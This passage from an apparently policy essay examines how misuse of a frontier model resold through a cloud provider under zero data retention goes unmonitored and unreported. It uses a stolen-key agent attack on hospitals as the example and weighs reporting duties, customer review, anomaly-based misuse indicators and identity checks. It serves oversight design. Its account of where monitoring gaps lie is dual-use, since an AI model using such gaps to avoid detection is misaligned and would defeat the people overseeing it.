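This seems unfair to Anthropic, which would have missed both deadlines before it first heard of the attack. But the unfairness is partly intended, because no developer would accept that risk without making its resellers promise to notify it. The law could also excuse a developer whose reseller broke a proper notification clause. A small developer would benefit too, since it could tell AWS that it had no choice but to insist on the clause.

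European data-protection law offers a partial precedent. As Cobbe and colleagues describe, the EU's Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be responsible for the processing of personal data it cannot access itself, if it influences how that processing happens. The Court also said that such an organisation is not usually responsible for parts of the chain it does not influence.

On the same reasoning, Anthropic could be responsible for AWS's review of Fable, because it requires the review. It would be much less responsible for Claude Opus 4.8, for which it requires no review. This is a serious problem because a developer could limit its responsibility by asking its resellers to check less. A legislature could avoid this by making developers responsible for all their resellers, but Anthropic would then be responsible for services where nobody had stored anything.

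*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that it makes little legal sense to hold one company wholly responsible for an outcome that several contributed to. It proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By those criteria, AWS should have a duty of its own because it had the knowledge and controlled the account, even though Anthropic contributed the model and its safeguards.

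### A legal duty on the company that runs the model

A law could require the inference operator to report a serious incident to the authorities and tell the developer. The US law on child sexual abuse already works roughly this way. In the example, AWS's deadlines would start on 7 June. If it had as long to report as a developer has now, its reports would be due on 9 and 22 June.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for involving cloud companies. It compares them with airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and with banks, which keep records and act against money laundering. It proposes that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should secure AI models against theft, keep records of use, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules.

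Their proposal doesn't directly apply to Bedrock, because it concerns companies that rent computing power to AI developers, and a footnote excludes services that offer ready-made models. The paper adds that cloud companies could still play these roles for such services if governments wanted to regulate them.

AWS can also check much more than Heim and colleagues assume a cloud company can, because it runs Fable itself and has the text. They argue that a cloud company can tell from billing and technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power it has used. Those data would not distinguish the thief's agent from an honest one.

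Proportionality is harder to achieve for the same reason. Heim and colleagues limit their scheme to the few large companies that can afford to train or run the most advanced systems at scale. Records about these companies raise fewer problems because most privacy law protects individuals. A thief can misuse Fable with only one key and a modest budget, so looking for thieves means checking traffic from many ordinary businesses, some of which contains their customers' personal data.

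As with SB 53, a duty that applies only once a company knows about misuse could encourage companies to know less. Under the EU rules in force in 2020, a hosting company was protected from liability for illegal material it did not know about. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) warned that cloud companies might prefer to "play dumb", because looking for misuse could give them duties they would otherwise avoid.

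A new reporting law could have the same effect. A legislature could address this by requiring minimum checks on the most capable models, whoever runs them. Customers that need zero data retention might then have to use less capable models.

A legal duty to monitor could solve another problem that Javadi and colleagues raise. Under the GDPR, a company normally needs a special justification to process sensitive data, such as health records. It may need the explicit consent of the people concerned, but it often can't identify them without reading the data. A law that requires monitoring in the public interest, with safeguards, could provide the justification in place of consent.

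LawAI, a legal research organisation, writes that the US federal privacy statute generally leaves AI companies enough flexibility to monitor their own services for misuse. Passing on what they find is harder. A new law could explicitly allow AWS to send Anthropic the information Anthropic needs to repair a safeguard.

AWS and Anthropic might both report the same attack, which would waste some officials' time. A shared case number would let officials match the reports. Having both could be useful, because AWS knows about the customer and Anthropic understands the model. A regulator would also need to know which company runs each version of a model and who reviews its traffic. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented the relationships between companies in these chains poorly. A short public register would be enough, and most of the information is already in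 the cloud providers' documentation, though someone would have to compare it across providers.

### Leaving the review to customers

Privacy is the main argument for customer review, but there is also a safety argument when keys are stolen. According to Anthropic, EFS looks specifically for signs of stolen or leaked credentials, and the payroll company can quickly ask its own staff whether they started an agent on Thursday night.

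But an honest customer may have good reasons to say as little as possible. The payroll company's employee put the key on a public website, and people died. If the company tells Anthropic everything on 21 June, it gives the victims' lawyers evidence against it. Its own lawyers might advise it to wait until the investigation is complete, which could take months.

Some customers also see control over the response as a benefit. One customer quoted in Anthropic's September 2026 announcement valued having control of "what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected".

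Customers could still review flagged conversations first, but if a customer did not explain a serious alert within 24 hours, AWS or Anthropic could gain permission to open the conversations. The payroll company's deadline would pass on Saturday, the day of the attack. A reviewer might then cut off the agent before it reached the last hospital, and would certainly know about Claude's role long before 21 June.

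This would mean giving someone outside the company a way to read encrypted records, which some customers joined EFS to avoid. They might accept it if the access expired, appeared in their own logs and covered only the conversations in the alert. A group of large banks told Anthropic that it had helped define when "a human is ever permitted to look", so exceptional access has evidently come up. The announcement does not include those conditions.

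A simpler requirement would help reporting almost as much. The contract could require the customer to tell the developer within a day that a serious alert was genuine and whether anyone might have been hurt, without sharing any prompts. This would not overcome the customer's fear of lawsuits, but a customer that signed such a clause and ignored it would be in a worse position in court.

### Sharing warning signs without the text

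AWS could also share signs of misuse without sharing what anyone wrote. Javadi and colleagues call these signs "misuse indicators", patterns in a customer's behaviour that may deserve investigation. Their examples involve facial recognition. A customer that uses it on many different faces over time may be running mass surveillance. The cloud company can notice the volume of requests without looking at the photographs.

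They describe two ways of finding such patterns. A company that knows what a particular kind of misuse looks like can search for it directly. Otherwise, it can work out what is normal for each customer, or for customers in general, and look for departures from it. Much of the necessary data already exists for billing, including the time and size of each request and the network address it came from.

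The second method works well for detecting stolen keys. Suppose the payroll company normally sends 2,000 requests a day, nearly all in office hours from Ohio. On the night of 3 June, someone uses its key to send 30,000 from an address in another country. This is suspicious whatever the requests contain, so AWS could notice it even for a model whose text it never stores. AWS would have had a day and a half to ask questions before the attack.

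*Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (Javadi, Norval and colleagues, 2021) tested parts of this idea. Clustering, which groups similar data together, showed promise for estimating how many different people's faces a customer had processed. It could also separate common patterns of use from unusual ones. The paper also lists questions to ask of any indicator, such as whether it needs metadata or content, whether it covers one customer or many, how long the company must keep records and how easily someone could evade it.

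An indicator can only suggest misuse, and unusual behaviour is often innocent. The payroll company might have launched a new product in Singapore. If AWS sent every such warning to Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, an honest business could lose access to all three because of one false alarm. Rivals that exchange information about customers may also face problems under competition law, especially if they seem to be agreeing on which customers to refuse.

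The companies could reduce both risks by sharing facts and each deciding for itself how to act on them. AWS would send the network address the thief used and a description of the pattern, leave out the payroll company's name, and let the warning expire after a few months. Each recipient would check its own service for the same signs and investigate before suspending anyone. A network address can still be personal data under the GDPR, so companies in Europe would need a legal basis to share even this much.

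Companies on both sides of the resale arrangements can share such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. As the Forum has publicly described it, the arrangement is voluntary and does not require members to tell Anthropic about a particular attack by a particular day. Developers outside the Forum may not receive warnings at all.

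Warnings of this kind would do more to stop the thief from moving to another cloud than to get his attack reported. If AWS sent Anthropic a suspicious address on 7 June without mentioning hospitals, Anthropic would have no reason to connect it with the deaths in Munich. The notice would also have to say that AWS suspected a link to a serious incident.

### Checking who the customer is

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and several proposals would extend this requirement to cloud companies. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues found few if any checks on who was using commercial AI services or why. They suggested that such checks could help a company understand its customers' purposes, although it would still see only one or two steps along the chain.

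California came close to requiring them. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing power to train one of the models the bill covered, the operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
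- keep the network addresses the customer used, with the date and time of each access
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models

The operator could have faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

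These duties would not have closed the gap between AWS and Anthropic. The thief only runs Fable, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it, so his use would not have triggered the checks. The bill also did not require operators to report misuse to the state or to a developer. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, starting when they learned of it or had facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had occurred, so Anthropic would still have been waiting for the police.

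The digital-rights group EFF (2024) objected on privacy grounds to an earlier version, which required operators to collect personal information and keep records for seven years. A cloud company that holds identity documents for thousands of customers becomes a target for thieves. The later version partly addressed this by letting operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of an individual's. That change would help freelance programmers less, as well as journalists who need to keep a source's work private.

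In 2024, the federal Department of Commerce also proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those that trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers who used enough computing power to train such models. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, one of the orders behind the proposal. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order, so the revocation did not necessarily end them, but the department does not seem to have issued a final rule.

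Even a strict version would miss the attack in the example, because the payroll company is American and would pass any identity check, and the thief has its key. Checks at sign-up work much better against someone who opens accounts under false names. To catch a stolen key, AWS would have to check again when a customer's behaviour changed, much as a bank queries an unusual payment. It could ask a known employee whether the company had started an agent at night from another country.

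Repeated checks would annoy honest customers and cost money. Large cloud companies could afford them more easily than small ones, which might make the large companies more dominant. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight through cloud companies could affect competition, and that customers might move to countries with weaker rules. Limiting the extra checks to the most capable models would reduce both effects.

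SB 1047's requirement to keep network addresses might have been more useful here than its identity checks, if it had applied to people who only run a model. The identity record for the stolen key leads to a payroll company in Ohio, but the address log could lead the police to the thief, unless he had connected through someone else's computer.
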